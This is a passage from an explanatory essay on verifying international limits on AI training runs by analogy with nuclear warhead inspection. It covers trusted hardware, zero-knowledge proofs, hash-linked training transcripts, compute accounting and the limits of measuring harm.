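This division of work solves much of the problem that Britain and Norway had with their box. The host doesn't need to trust the inspectors' chips as long as the chips can't send anything out. Once the chips have held a secret model, though, the host will probably refuse to let the inspectors take them home, just as the host of a warhead inspection would keep the module that had processed the warhead's radiation data.

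*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply its own computers and that the two sides compare the computers' answers, so that a doctored computer could not determine the result by itself. If the answers differ, both sides will know that something is wrong, but not whose computer is at fault.

Joint design is still useful for the smaller devices that collect evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs. Inspectors and hosts would both examine the designs and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. The partners in the nuclear project reached much the same conclusion.

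One-word answers can leak secrets if the inspectors ask enough questions. For example, a long series of tests that each check whether a particular weight is positive would reveal part of the model. The host will therefore want to read every test before it runs. Shavit, however, sees an advantage in inspectors keeping some of their methods secret, as the IAEA does, so that hosts cannot prepare for them. To satisfy both sides, the host could hand over its hashes before the inspectors reveal the test, then check the test for leaks before the cluster runs it, although each secret test would work as a surprise only once.

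Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic methods that inspired the neutron comparison of warheads, could remove the need for a trusted room. The host would publish a mathematical proof that a secret computation followed the rules, and anyone could check it. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, some systems prove every training update, while others prove only a property of the training run or the finished model.

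According to Liu and Sharma, proving every update is usually too slow to be practical. They cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that needs less computation and shows that a secret language model reaches a claimed score on chosen text. That could confirm how well the model performs, but on its own it would not show what data the host had used or left out.

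### When an honest run fails

A large check gives an honest host many chances to fail. Suppose a correct segment falls outside the tolerance once in 1,000 reruns. If inspectors rerun 300 segments, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

A "failed" result also doesn't show how large the mismatch was, and neither does a red light on an information barrier. The two sides could agree on a middle result for small mismatches, like the yellow light at Jülich, and follow it with a rerun on the type of chip used originally.

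Inspectors of a training run are better off here than the team at Jülich, who could not repair their gap in custody. A digital record doesn't change with time, so inspectors can rerun a doubtful segment and its neighbours as often as they like, provided the host keeps the files. Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by letting the trainer delete segments the checker had not chosen. A treaty that allowed this would save the host money but leave inspectors with less to examine after a failure.

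### Is it the real run, and the only one?

The initialization problem also arises in AI inspections, because an inspector could confirm every segment of a genuine training transcript that belongs to a different model from the one the host cares about.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their procedure, which would let someone record one run and submit the model from another. They describe closing it by checking that the weights at the end of each segment match those at the start of the next, and that the last weights match the submitted model. The inspectors need only the hashes for this, so they can check all 10,000 links without rerunning anything.

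Inspectors would also need to check how the chain begins, because a host could divide one long run into several short ones, each starting where the last ended, and claim that each was below the size limit. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number, called a seed. After training, inspectors need to know that the model they checked is the one the host uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a May 2026 meeting thought current methods could show which version of a model is running.

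With these links in place, an AI inspector could follow one model from its first random weights to its use. No one has yet tracked a warhead that completely. Reinforcement learning would be the hardest part of training to cover. Shavit suggests that hosts commit to their training data in advance, which makes a transcript harder to forge, but in some reinforcement learning the data don't exist until the model produces them.

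It is much harder to show that the declared run is the only one. A pit can be in only one place, but a host can copy weights without leaving a trace and continue training the copy elsewhere. Inspectors therefore have to account for the chips' time as well as the model's history.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips, which gives it 300,000 chip-days of computing in a 30-day month, and its declared work accounts for 95% of that. The other 15,000 chip-days may be idle time, repairs or secret work. By Shavit's figures, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take about 3,640 chip-days on H100s running at full speed. The gap could therefore hide four such runs, but not one about 30 times larger, which would take about 115,000 chip-days. The rule's size limit determines how exact the accounts must be.

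Power meters and the network can both help with the accounts. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on these links distinguished training from ordinary use.

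*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* addresses the same problem with a device at the edge of the site that would hash everything entering or leaving. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash. Glass splitters on the fibre would let the host see exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. If the host misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random demands would have about a 96% chance of exposing it. The device would not stop a secret training run inside the building, but it would make the finished model hard to send out over the network.

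All these methods cover only chips that the inspectors know about. Shavit also expects some known chips to be exempt at first, because there is no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

### Measuring computation and measuring harm

Fujimoto and Benz object that AI has nothing like the physical measurements used in arms control, and their objection applies more strongly to checking a training run than to counting chips. In their example, a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Researchers are trying to read the internal workings of AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz write that these methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

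The objection is right about harm, but a treaty can also make rules about computation, where the evidence is at least as objective as a neutron count. Inspectors can check whether a hash matches and whether a rerun produces weights within an agreed distance of the recorded ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Could rivals agree on the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The run used fewer than an agreed number of operations | Linked hashes and reruns | Yes, if the transcript is genuine |
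| The training data contained no text from an agreed list | A search of the recorded data, with reruns | Largely, though small additions could escape |
| Less than an agreed share of the updates used reinforcement learning | Training code and reruns | Yes, if they define the term first |
| The model scores below an agreed level on a named test | Running the test on the trusted cluster | Yes, about the score |
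| The model could not help anyone carry out a serious attack | No agreed test | No |

The fourth claim is easily mistaken for the fifth. A trusted cluster can prove that a model scored 30% on a test of hacking skill, but whether 30% is safe depends on whether the test covers the right skills and whether the model could do better with improved instructions or a little more training. Scher and Thiergart write that the science of such tests is still at an early stage, so secure computers and genuine models would not be enough to verify many of the properties that matter.

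Nuclear measurements have a similar limit, since a green light does not prove that a container holds a bomb. But physicists understand well how plutonium makes an explosion possible, so governments can agree that removing it removes a danger. The link between the amount of computation and what a model can do is much weaker. Baker and colleagues say that even perfect proof that a limit on operations was kept would not show whether the limit addresses the danger it was meant for.

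This makes rules about computation useful, but only for a time. As developers find more efficient methods, they can reach the same abilities with less computing, and a limit that once covered the most dangerous models will start to miss some of them. Inspectors could then correctly report that every host had complied, even if some hosts had trained dangerous models below the limit.
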